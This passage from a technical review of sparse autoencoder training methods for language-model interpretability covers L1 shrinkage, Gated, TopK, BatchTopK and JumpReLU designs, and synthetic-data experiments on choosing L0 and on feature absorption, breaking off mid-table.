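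### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty also makes the activations of latents that ought to be active too small. To see this, take a vector that consists of one feature with unit direction $\mathbf{d}$ and true strength $a$, and a latent that has learned exactly that direction. If the latent's activation is $f$, the loss is

$$(a-f)^2 + \lambda f, \qquad f \ge 0 .$$

Its derivative, $-2(a-f)+\lambda$, is zero at $f = a - \lambda/2$. If that value is negative, the loss rises from $f = 0$ onwards, so the minimum is at zero. Together,

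$$f^* = \max\!\left(0,\; a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

With $a = 3$ and λ = 1, the best activation is 2.5. A perfect reconstruction would have a loss of 0 + 3 = 3, while 2.5 gives 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. Every feature loses the same 0.5, so weak features lose a larger share, and those with strengths of 0.5 or below vanish:

| True strength | Best activation at λ = 1 | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 17% |
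| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 83% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 100% |

The threshold is partly useful because it also removes small false readings caused by interference. The penalty is needed for deciding which latents are active, but it biases the estimate of how active they are. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues therefore separate these two jobs of the encoder in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

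Wright and Sharkey (2024) derived this result in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* and looked for the effect in Pythia-70M. In five of the six layers, the reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the original vectors. In the last layer they were 99.5% as long.

Not all of that shortfall is shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that even an unbiased autoencoder produces reconstructions that are too short if it misses part of the vector. If the error is 10% of the average squared length, unbiased reconstructions are about 5% too short. They therefore measure shrinkage by finding the single rescaling factor for all the reconstructions that minimises the error. By that measure too, L1-trained autoencoders shrink their outputs, and a larger λ increases the shrinkage.

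Wright and Sharkey also tried a repair. They gave each latent an adjustable scale, froze the encoder so that the same latents stayed active, and trained briefly without the penalty. Adjusting only the scales and the decoder bias cut the squared error by 6% and undid 16% of the damage to the language model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Adjusting the decoder directions as well raised these figures to 9% and 24%.

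The repair also tested the formula, which predicts that every latent loses the same amount, however strong or common its feature is. As predicted, the amount that fine-tuning restored was almost unrelated to activation strength (a correlation of −0.08 on log strength). But it was clearly related to how often the latent was active (0.57 on log frequency), which the formula does not predict. The derivation treats each latent alone, so interference between latents may explain the difference.

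Rescaling the latents does not fully undo the harm caused by the L1 penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze an L1-trained autoencoder for a one-layer transformer and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to their own design, which does not apply the penalty to the estimate of each latent's size. The rest of the gap suggests that L1 training also learns worse encoder and decoder directions. TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders go further and control the number of active latents without penalising their size.

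### What a value of λ means

The amount $\lambda/2$ is in the same units as the activations, so λ has to grow in proportion to the length of the vectors. At λ = 1, a feature of strength 300 would lose only 0.17% of its strength. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* describes a run in which the same coefficient produced vastly different sparsity in different layers.

The shrinkage also depends on how the squared error is scaled. Bricken and colleagues average it over the $n$ entries of the vector instead of summing it, which makes the shrinkage $\lambda n/2$. Wright and Sharkey also average, and set λ to 0.002 for 512 dimensions, so each activation should lose about 0.51, almost the same as with λ = 1 in the summed loss. Chaudhry and colleagues halve the squared error, which makes the shrinkage λ.

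*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) uses the unsquared distance and sets λ to 0.1. Both terms then grow in proportion to the activations, so rescaling the activations doesn't change the trade-off that λ sets. In the one-feature case, the loss $|a-f| + 0.1f$ is lowest at $f = a$, so there is no shrinkage. If the other latents leave an error of size $e$ at right angles to this feature, the best activation is about $a - 0.1e$.

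Published coefficients therefore vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues used 0.00086 in one experiment, while Anthropic recommends a default of 5 for vectors rescaled to an average length of $\sqrt{n}$. One argument for that scale is that a vector of length $\sqrt{n}$ typically has a component of about 1 along a random direction, whatever $n$ is. At λ = 5, the threshold $\lambda/2$ is about 2.5 times that component, regardless of model size. Even so, λ = 5 gave an L0 of 39 on the MLP of a one-layer transformer and 70 on an MLP in a four-layer transformer.

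The derivation does not determine the best λ. Losses computed with different values of λ weight the L1 penalty differently, so the lowest loss does not identify the best setting. Templeton and colleagues found that low loss at λ = 5 tended to accompany interpretable latents, but they had little confidence that 5 was optimal.

### Raising the penalty gradually

Most recipes start with λ at zero and raise it during training. At the start the directions are random and capture little of any vector. Suppose an active latent's direction has a dot product of 0.3 with the missing part. At λ = 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to the latent's activation is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so training lowers the activation, perhaps until the latent is off on every input and no longer receives a gradient. At λ = 0.1 the derivative is −0.5, so the latent stays on and training can improve its direction.

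Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, described the same problem in autoencoders for images of handwritten digits. When they allowed only 15 active units from the start, a few units took over groups of images early on and the rest stopped learning. They instead began with 100 active units and reduced the number to 15 over the first half of training.

Anthropic's 2024 recipe raises λ linearly over the first 5% of training, or 10,000 steps in a default run of 200,000. A later recipe on the Transformer Circuits Thread raises it over the entire run, as does the 2025 work on visual discovery. According to Decode Research's example code, a warm-up can help avoid too many dead latents at the start. This explanation is plausible, but the recipes don't compare different warm-ups, so they don't show how much a warm-up helps or how long it should last.

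### One pass or many

For a fixed dictionary, finding the activations that minimise the loss is a classic problem in statistics, known as the Lasso. An iterative solver starts with all activations at zero and repeats the update

$$\mathbf{f} \leftarrow \text{ReLU}\Big(\mathbf{f} + \eta\big(2W_d^{\top}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d-W_d\mathbf{f}) - \lambda\big)\Big),$$

where η is the step size. If η is ½, the result after one update is $\text{ReLU}(W_d^{\top}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d) - \lambda/2)$. This is a sparse autoencoder's encoder, with its rows equal to the decoder directions and every bias equal to −λ/2. The later updates take account of what the other active latents already explain. In the background's example of interference, one pass left latent 5 wrongly on at 0.76 beside latent 4. A solver with λ = 0.4 and small enough steps ends with latent 5 off and latent 4 at 1.8.

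Each update takes roughly as much compute as a full pass through the autoencoder, and a solver may need a hundred updates per vector. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods but chose a single pass, both to save compute and because they worried that a solver might be "too strong" and find features the language model cannot use.

Encoding in a single pass gives a worse sparse code than the best one possible. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) call this difference the amortisation gap. They prove that the gap must be nonzero for some inputs when there are more features than dimensions and any two features can be active together.

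To prove this, let $c_{ij}$ be latent $j$'s reading, before the ReLU, when only feature $i$ is active, with strength 1. The correct code requires $c_{ii} = 1$. The other readings may be negative, because the ReLU sets them to zero. But when features $i$ and $j$ are both active, their readings add up, and latent $j$ gets $1 + c_{ij}$. The correct value is 1, so $c_{ij}$ must be zero. If this holds for every pair of $N$ features, the readings form an $N \times N$ identity matrix, which has rank $N$. But the readings all come from a vector with only $M < N$ dimensions, so the rank can be at most $M$. This is also why the readout for the two features stored in one number in the background works when either is active alone but fails when both are.

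This is a worst-case result about recovering every possible code exactly. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge earlier theorems showing that a one-pass encoder can recover most randomly drawn codes if its weights start close to the right dictionary. Experiments are therefore needed to measure the gap on real activations.

Overlapping directions probably widen the gap between the encoder's code and the Lasso solution. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that overlap makes the Lasso solution unstable, and therefore hard for a shallow encoder to approximate. If two active directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, a small change in the activation vector can change the best code by about three times as much. At 0.99, the factor is ten. Chaudhry and colleagues propose adding a penalty on squared latent activations, which stabilizes the solution, and reducing the L1 penalty on latents that are consistently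 active, which limits shrinkage.

O'Neill and colleagues also tested stronger encoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with 16,896 latents and 406 million tokens. They compared the usual single-step encoder with one that had an extra hidden layer. The larger encoder had a lower normalised error (0.055 against 0.061) and fewer active latents (31 against 36), but twice as many dead latents (22% against 11%). In an automated interpretability test of 500 latents from each, the median F1 score was 0.83 for the larger encoder and about 0.6 for the standard one. An iterative method with 100 steps per batch also scored about 0.6, but the team had not optimised it for an experiment of this size.

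They conclude that simple encoders are not necessary for interpretability. The experiment supports this, at least for one layer of one small model, but it does not settle the worry that an encoder can be too strong, because a latent can have an accurate description and still correspond to nothing the language model uses. They also argue that limiting the encoder to one step is too restrictive, since a transformer builds its activations through many attention and MLP layers. This is partly convincing, because the later layers together can also compute far more than one step. Testing it would require checking whether those layers respond to the extra features that a stronger encoder finds.

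Rajamanoharan and colleagues leave that question open too, but they judged dictionaries separately from their encoders by keeping the trained decoder directions and using a greedy search to choose the active latents. Among L1-trained dictionaries, one trained with about 100 active latents gave better reconstructions than one trained with about 10, even when the search was limited to 10. They caution that many of those 100 latents may have been barely active. If the result holds, a strong L1 penalty worsens the dictionary as well as adding error directly.

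## Methods that set the number of active latents directly

With the L1 penalty, a researcher chooses λ and learns the resulting L0 only after training, so reaching a target L0 such as 50 can take several runs. The penalty also shrinks the activations. Four designs published in 2024 address one or both of these problems. In the plain encoder, one number determines both whether a latent is active and how active it is. All four designs separate the two, but switching a latent on is a discontinuous jump, which provides no useful gradient for training.

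Below, $z_i$ is the pre-activation of latent $i$, the number the encoder computes before any nonlinear function.

### Gated autoencoders

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the preprint of the Gated paper discussed above, compute two numbers for each latent. The gate value $g_i$ decides whether the latent is active, and a separate estimate decides its size:

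$$g_i = \mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d) + b_i^{\text{gate}}, \qquad f_i = \begin{cases}\text{ReLU}\big(e^{r_i}\,\mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d) + b_i^{\text{mag}}\big) & \text{if } g_i > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Both numbers use the same encoder row $\mathbf{w}_i$, so the design adds only a scale $r_i$ and a second bias per latent. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i \text{ReLU}(g_i) + \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{gate}}\|^2 .$$

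The middle term is an L1 penalty on the gate values alone. In the last term, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{gate}}$ is what the decoder would output if the positive gate values were the activations. This term is necessary because the on/off step passes no gradient back to the gate. With it, the derivative of the loss with respect to an open gate's value is $\lambda - 2(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{gate}})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$, which has the same form as in a plain L1 autoencoder. The gradient from the last term is not used to update the decoder, so the shrunken gate values don't distort the dictionary. Letting that gradient through reduced performance.

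In the single-feature example used to derive shrinkage, with λ = 1, training brings the gate value to $a - 0.5$ and the activation to $a$, where $a$ is the feature's strength. Features with strengths of 0.5 or below still get an activation of zero, but a feature of strength 0.6 gets an activation of 0.6 instead of 0.1.

The team compared the design with L1 autoencoders on Google's Gemma 7B. A Gated training step needs 50% more compute because the decoder runs twice, so they gave the L1 autoencoders 196,608 latents and the Gated ones 131,072. These are runs from layer 20 with nearly equal L0:

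| Site | L0 (L1, Gated) | Rise in prediction loss, L1 | Rise in prediction loss, Gated | Output size relative to the best size (L1, Gated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 27.8, 28.0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.88, 1.00 |
| MLP output | 24.5, 24.4 | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.87, 1.00 |
| Attention output | 18.7, 18.7 | 0.0065 | 0.0040 | 0.76, 1.02 |

The shrinkage is gone, and the damage to the language model falls by 30% to 50%. The comparison is less clean at other layers. In the residual stream at layer 6, none of the nine L1 runs kept more than 39% of its latents alive, while most Gated runs kept over 90%, so part of the Gated advantage there may come from having more live latents.

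Gated autoencoders still require trial and error in choosing λ, because λ determines L0 only indirectly. In a blinded study, raters scored Gated latents 0.13 points higher for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 2, but the 90% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.26.

### TopK

Gao and colleagues took up the idea of *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, the 2013 paper on images, and kept only the $k$ largest pre-activations for each token:

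$$\mathbf{f} = \text{TopK}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 .$$

L0 is now $k$, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. For a latent that makes the top $k$, the derivative of the loss with respect to its activation is $-2\,\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$, where $\mathbf{r}$ is again the part of the vector missing from the reconstruction. This derivative no longer includes the constant λ, which pulled every activation down.

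Gao and colleagues checked for shrinkage by freezing the decoder and the set of active latents, then searching for the activation sizes that gave the lowest error. The best sizes were on average larger than the encoder's in L1 autoencoders, but not in TopK autoencoders. Correcting the sizes closed only part of the gap in error between the two designs, so avoiding shrinkage explains only part of TopK's advantage.

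With 32,768 latents, TopK had a lower error than L1 at the same L0 and a similar error to Gated. At an L0 of 128, TopK's advantage over L1 grew as the dictionaries got wider.

Latents outside the top $k$ get no gradient from this loss, so many can die. Gao and colleagues therefore added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error the active ones leave. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) gives the usual settings as 512 dead latents and a weight of 1/32 for the auxiliary loss.

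TopK autoencoders also overfit to their $k$. As a user raises the number of active latents above the training value, reconstruction improves slightly and then gets much worse. Gao and colleagues prevented this by adding one-eighth of the loss at $4k$ to the loss at $k$, but doing so slightly raised the error at $k$.

A more basic limitation is that every token gets exactly $k$ active latents, whether it is a comma or the key word of a legal argument. Gao and colleagues called this probably suboptimal and would have preferred to fix only the average number across tokens.

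### BatchTopK

Bussmann and colleagues fix the average number of active latents per token at $k$. For a batch of $B$ tokens, they keep the $B \times k$ largest pre-activations across the whole batch and set the rest to zero. The loss, including the auxiliary loss for dead latents, is the same as in TopK, as is the gradient for the surviving latents.

Suppose a batch has two tokens with three candidate activations each, and $k = 1$:

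| | Candidates | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 5, 4, 1 | 5 | 5, 4 |
| Token 2 | 2, 0.5, 0.3 | 2 | nothing |

L0 is 1 in both cases. If the three directions are at right angles and the candidates are the true strengths, dropping a candidate adds its square to the error. The total error is then 17.34 for TopK and 5.34 for BatchTopK. With BatchTopK, the error on token 1 falls from 17 to 1, but the error on token 2 rises from 0.34 to 4.34 because its reconstruction is just the decoder's fixed offset. BatchTopK selects latents to reduce the total error rather than each token's error, so a token whose features are all weak may have no active latents.

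One trained autoencoder used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the lowest counts were for the start-of-text token, which carries little information.

Ranking across a batch makes a token's active latents depend on which other tokens are in the batch. To avoid this when the autoencoder is used, Bussmann and colleagues switch to a fixed threshold after training. They set it to the average, over many batches, of the smallest activation kept in each batch. In the example, the smallest activation kept is 4. If it were 3 in a second batch, the threshold would be 3.5, and a latent would be active whenever its pre-activation exceeded 3.5. L0 should stay near $k$ on text like the training text, but can drift on other text. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same conversion.

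Bussmann and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on activations from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, using 1 billion tokens and an L0 of 16, 32 or 64. BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than TopK at the same L0 on both models, with few exceptions across dictionary widths, and it generally degraded the model's predictions less. They did not test whether the latents were interpretable.

### JumpReLU

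The converted BatchTopK autoencoder has one threshold for all latents. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, instead learn a separate threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent and penalise the number of active latents:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}\|_0 ,$$

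where $\|\mathbf{f}\|_0$ is the number of active latents on that token. In the two-token example, thresholds of 3, 3 and 0.8 would keep all three candidates of token 1 and none of token 2. No single threshold could keep the 1 and drop the 2. Separate thresholds help if some features are naturally weak, or if some latents pick up more interference than others.

Once trained, a Gated autoencoder computes the same function as a JumpReLU autoencoder with a threshold of $b_i^{\text{mag}} - e^{r_i} b_i^{\text{gate}}$. JumpReLU's new contribution is its training method.

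The new penalty does not cause shrinkage. For a single feature of strength $a$, an active latent adds a penalty of λ whatever its size, and an inactive one adds $a^2$ of reconstruction error. The loss is therefore lowest when the latent is active at full strength for $a > \sqrt{\lambda}$ and inactive otherwise. With λ = 0.25 the cutoff is 0.5, the same as for the L1 penalty at λ = 1.

The thresholds are hard to train, because a tiny change in $\theta_i$ usually changes nothing on a given token and the gradient is zero. The average loss over all tokens does change smoothly, though. Raising $\theta_i$ slightly switches the latent off on the few tokens whose pre-activation was just above it. The derivative of the average loss is

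$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})\;\big|\; z_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\; p_i(\theta_i) .$$

Here $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of tokens at the threshold. The expectation is the reconstruction error that switching the latent off would add on those tokens, and λ is the penalty it would save. (The formula counts the latent at half its strength in $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, midway between on and off.)

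Suppose $\theta_i$ = 0.5 and λ = 0.25. If $\mathbf{d}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})$ averages 0.4 at the threshold, the bracket is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, and gradient descent lowers the threshold, so the latent is active more often. If the dot product averages 0.1, the bracket is −0.15 and gradient descent raises the threshold.

A batch hardly ever contains a token exactly at the threshold, so the method uses tokens within a small window of width ε around it:

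$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{\text{tokens with } |z_i-\theta_i| < \varepsilon/2} \Big(2\theta_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}) - \lambda\Big),$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch. A narrow window makes this estimate noisy and a wide one makes it biased. Rajamanoharan and colleagues settled on ε = 0.001 for vectors with an average squared norm of 1. In code, they replace the zero derivative of the jump with this smoothed one, a trick known as a straight-through estimator. Only the thresholds receive the smoothed gradient. The encoder and decoder weights train on reconstruction error alone, as in TopK.

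JumpReLU is less convenient than TopK because λ again determines L0 only indirectly. It also adds two settings, the window width and the starting threshold.

Both JumpReLU and TopK produced more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than Gated autoencoders did, but these were always fewer than 0.06% of all latents. In an autoencoder with 131,072 latents, 0.06% is about 79 latents, which would add about 8 or more to L0. In a June 2024 comparison on Transformer Circuits, Anthropic researchers also found that methods that reduce shrinkage tend to produce very frequent latents. They considered these frequent latents a problem at high L0. At low L0, the latents from these methods were at least comparable in quality to those of standard autoencoders.

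### Steering JumpReLU towards a target

The smoothed gradient works for any penalty that depends on the count. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used this to aim for a chosen L0, written $L^*$, with the penalty

$$\lambda\left(\frac{\|\mathbf{f}\|_0}{L^*}-1\right)^2 .$$

The penalty raises the thresholds when too many latents are active and lowers them when too few are. With λ = 1 on Gemma 2 9B, the trained autoencoders were close to their target L0, and the trade-off between L0 and damage to the model's predictions was about the same as under the ordinary count penalty.

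If training applies this formula to each token separately, as written, the loss discourages differences between tokens in the number of active latents, which partly brings back the uniform count of TopK. For example, with a target of 50, a token with 10 active latents and a token with 90 each incur a penalty of 0.64λ, even though their average is 50.

McDougall and colleagues used a similar penalty, $\lambda\,(2/L^*)\,(\|\mathbf{f}\|_0 - L^*)^2$, for the second Gemma suite. They chose the scaling so that when the number of active latents was twice the target $L^*$, the gradient on the thresholds would roughly match that of the plain count penalty (differentiating gives $4\lambda$ for this penalty and $\lambda$ for the plain one). They also added a penalty on very frequent latents. This is easy with JumpReLU because a latent's frequency is its average on/off state over a batch, so the same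 smoothed gradient applies.

### Anthropic's version of JumpReLU

In January 2025, Anthropic published a JumpReLU recipe with a different penalty:

$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh\big(4 f_i\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\big) .$$

The tanh function rises steeply from zero, then flattens out at 1. With a unit-length direction, an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.38 to the sum, 0.5 contributes 0.96, and 2 contributes almost exactly 1. The sum is therefore close to a count of the active latents, but unlike a count it has a gradient that pushes weak activations down, while strong ones hardly shrink. Anthropic suggests λ = 20 as a default. At that value, the loss in the one-feature case is lowest with the latent off if the feature's strength is below about 4.5 (the square root of 20), and with the latent at almost full strength if it is above that.

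The recipe also lets the smoothed gradient flow to all the parameters, so the encoder can learn to keep a pre-activation below its threshold. Anthropic uses a much wider window too, with ε = 2 for vectors with an average length of $\sqrt{n}$. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, that length is 64, so the window is about 0.03 on the scale of the original method, or about 30 times as wide as the original. A further, very small penalty on latents below their threshold gives them a gradient and greatly reduces the number of dead latents.

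Training starts with about 10,000 latents active on each vector. Anthropic did not test all of these choices separately.

The only comparison of ease of use comes from one practitioner's informal 2025 post, *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*. The post reports that the original JumpReLU method needed about 2 billion tokens, and that for roughly the first billion, L0 barely fell and changing λ seemed to do nothing. With Anthropic's recipe, L0 responded to λ without such a long run. The post doesn't establish which of Anthropic's changes was responsible.

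It also reports that Anthropic's version beat BatchTopK at high L0 on sparse probing, which tests whether a labelled concept can be read from a few latents (16 in this case). The author suspects that separate thresholds stay closer to the right values when L0 is too high. Researchers can study which L0 is right using synthetic data, where the answer is known.

### How the methods compared

The JumpReLU paper has the largest of the original comparisons. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained autoencoders with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B activations from 8 billion tokens, at three layers and three sites. At a given L0, JumpReLU consistently damaged the model's predictions less than Gated and matched or slightly beat TopK. Five human raters judged 405 latents in total and found those from the three kinds of autoencoder about equally interpretable.

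Bussmann and colleagues got a different ranking. On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK beat JumpReLU on both reconstruction error and damage to predictions at every L0. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error at every L0, but did less damage to predictions only at an L0 of 16.

The length of training may explain some of the disagreement. Bussmann and colleagues trained for 1 billion tokens. According to the informal post, that is about when L0 begins to respond under the original JumpReLU method. If their runs behaved the same way, JumpReLU had not finished training. Matching L0 is also harder for JumpReLU because it requires a search over λ, while the other two methods reach the target L0 by construction.

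Each of these papers ranks its own method first or tied for first. The teams probably knew how to tune their own methods better than their rivals', so I would not read much into small differences between TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU. The improvement over plain L1 is better supported, since separate teams found it on different models.

Even that improvement depends partly on what L0 counts. L1 autoencoders tend to have many barely active latents, which raise L0 while adding little to the reconstruction. In the Gated paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that pruning after training, which takes little compute, might close some of the gap. Gao and colleagues found that training with a weak L1 penalty and applying TopK or a threshold afterwards sometimes worked better than training with a strong penalty, so some of the gain at matched L0 is available without a new training method.

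### What recent releases use

Suites released in 2025 and 2026 have moved away from the plain L1 penalty, but no single replacement has become standard. The second Gemma suite uses JumpReLU with targets between 10 and 150 active latents. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, it was also trained with a version of the Matryoshka loss, which trains smaller portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the vector on their own.

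*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* also uses JumpReLU, with the ordinary count penalty. It bases this choice on the earlier comparisons and the performance of the first Gemma suite, so the choice is not independent evidence that JumpReLU is better.

*Qwen-Scope* uses TopK, as He and colleagues did for Llama in 2024, with $k$ set to 50 or 100. For most of its models, users can compare the two settings at the same dictionary width, but for Qwen3-30B-A3B the autoencoders with $k$ = 100 are also four times as wide as those with $k$ = 50, so a difference between the two sets could come from either $k$ or the width.

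## Experiments on synthetic data with known features

Researchers have no list of a language model's features to check a trained dictionary against, so they also train autoencoders on artificial activation vectors built from features they chose themselves.

They start by picking one direction of length 1 for each feature. For each sample, they decide at random which features are active. Each feature has a set probability, and the draws can be correlated, so that two features occur together more or less often than chance. They then give each active feature $i$ a strength $m_i$ and add up the directions $\mathbf{v}_i$:

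$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} m_i\,\mathbf{v}_i .$$

The synthetic data follows the superposition hypothesis, under which the vector for the token "Canada" might be the sum of directions for countries, North America and words starting with C. Researchers train an autoencoder on the synthetic vectors alone, then compare its decoder directions with the known features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

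With synthetic data, researchers also know the average number of active features per sample, called the true L0. They can build the correct dictionary by hand and compute its loss to check whether the training objective favors it.

### Training with too few active latents

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that L0 has a correct value and that training with a different one corrupts the latents. Most papers treat L0 as a free choice that trades sparsity against reconstruction error.

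Their smallest dataset has five features at right angles, each active in 40% of samples, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 is positively correlated with the other four, which are uncorrelated with each other. A BatchTopK autoencoder trained at an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. The team then trained one at an L0 of 1.8, starting from the correct dictionary so that any change had to come from training. The latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of feature 0 but no component of each other. When the correlation was negative, they gained a negative component of feature 0 instead, and when there was no correlation, they gained none. In a language model, negative mixing could add a meaningless "minus Harry Potter" component to a latent for French poetry.

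The main experiment has 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. Autoencoders trained with an L0 of 11 recover the features. With an L0 of 18, some latents mix features, but many are still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent is affected, and the latents for frequent features are especially bad.

The reconstruction loss causes this. On 100,000 samples at an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88. On a trade-off curve of error against L0, the correct dictionary would therefore look worse than a wrong one at any L0 under 11. Comparing training methods at the same L0 has the same weakness whenever that L0 is too low.

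Two theorems explain the result. The first applies to an autoencoder that has two latents but can use only one at a time, trained on two features at right angles that sometimes occur together. The dictionary with the lowest expected error then mixes the features. For example, suppose feature 1 occurs alone in 40% of samples and together with feature 2 in another 40%, always at strength 1. If latent 1 points along feature 1, the reconstruction omits feature 2 whenever both occur, and the average error is 0.4. Turning latent 1 to (0.83, 0.55) raises the error on feature 1 alone from 0 to 0.31 but cuts the error on the pair from 1 to 0.08, so the average falls to 0.15. Keeping latent 1 along feature 1 and pointing latent 2 halfway between the features would bring the error to zero, but then no latent would represent feature 2 by itself.

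The second theorem extends this to any number of features. If some samples have more active features than the number of latents the autoencoder may use at once, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. Turning one latent slightly towards a feature that the reconstruction omits always lowers the error, so training moves away from the correct dictionary even when it starts there.

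The proofs assume an autoencoder without biases whose encoder and decoder share their weights. In that case, turning a latent towards the omitted feature always reduces the loss, whatever the correlation, so the theorems don't explain why the experiments found negative mixing or none. The decoder's bias probably explains those results. It can add the average amount of an omitted feature to every reconstruction, and a latent then helps only by correcting that average up or down. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reports a bias doing this in an autoencoder with a single latent, trained on two independent features. The autoencoder's bias included the feature without a latent at a strength of 0.2, exactly the probability that the feature was active.

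Lowering L0 during training can fix the mistakes caused by starting too high, but raising it does not fully fix those caused by starting too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started runs on the 50-feature data at an L0 of 20 or 2, moved it steadily to 11 over 25,000 steps, and held it there for another 5,000. The run that started at 20 recovered the features. The run that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end, probably because those latents were a good solution at low L0 and training could not easily move away from them. This is a reason to begin training with many active latents, as recipes that gradually raise the sparsity penalty already do.

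### Decoder similarity as a diagnostic

On a real model the true L0 is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measurement that needs only the dictionary. If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their decoder directions resemble each other. The diagnostic is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the $m$ latents:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)\right| .$$

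Suppose two latents represent features at right angles, but both also contain a third feature with weight 0.3. Their cosine similarity is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of 0. On the 50-feature data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed near the true L0 when the team used JumpReLU and when it put the features in only 40 dimensions, so that they overlapped.

The language-model check compared the diagnostic, $c_{\text{dec}}$, with sparse probing on more than 100 labelled tasks. It used BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents, trained on 500 million tokens at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. The curve of $c_{\text{dec}}$ against L0 had a clear minimum for Llama and a long, shallow valley for Gemma. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below an elbow at about 200, and probing performance was best near that elbow.

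At layer 12 of Gemma, the minimum was near an L0 of 200 for BatchTopK and nearer 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. JumpReLU also had much better probing results at high L0, and the authors suspect this is partly because it has a separate threshold for each latent. At an L0 of 750, BatchTopK's single threshold seemed too low for some latents and too high for others.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most open autoencoders have too low an L0, since values below 100 are very common on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. Their evidence is suggestive but covers only a few layers of two small models. The best L0 also depends on dictionary width, so an L0 of 200 is not a target for every dictionary. When they trained an autoencoder with 25 latents on the 50-feature data, the best L0 was about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most frequent.

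The paper acknowledges that $c_{\text{dec}}$ is better at ruling out an L0 that is far too low than at finding the best one, because some minima are broad. It also agrees imperfectly with probing, especially at high L0, and requires training a series of autoencoders. An automatic version that adjusts L0 during training worked very well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The paper recommends using $c_{\text{dec}}$ alongside probing where labelled tasks exist, and suggests it is most useful in fields such as biology, where such tasks may not exist.

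Another problem is that the proof behind the $c_{\text{dec}}$ diagnostic assumes the model's features are orthogonal. The directions for related features such as "cat" and "dog" may have a positive cosine similarity, and then the dictionary with the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$ may not be the correct one.

### Feature absorption

Even with the right number of latents, the sparsity objective can distort features that form a hierarchy. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give the example of a parent feature, "starts with S", that is active whenever its child feature, "short", is active. An autoencoder can activate one fewer latent for the word "short" by adding the parent's direction to the child's latent and switching the parent's latent off. They call this feature absorption.

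Suppose the parent occurs alone in 20% of samples and with the child in 5%, with both features at strength 1 and at right angles. Both of these solutions reconstruct every sample perfectly:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Child latent's decoder direction | "short" | "short" plus "starts with S", scaled to length 1 |
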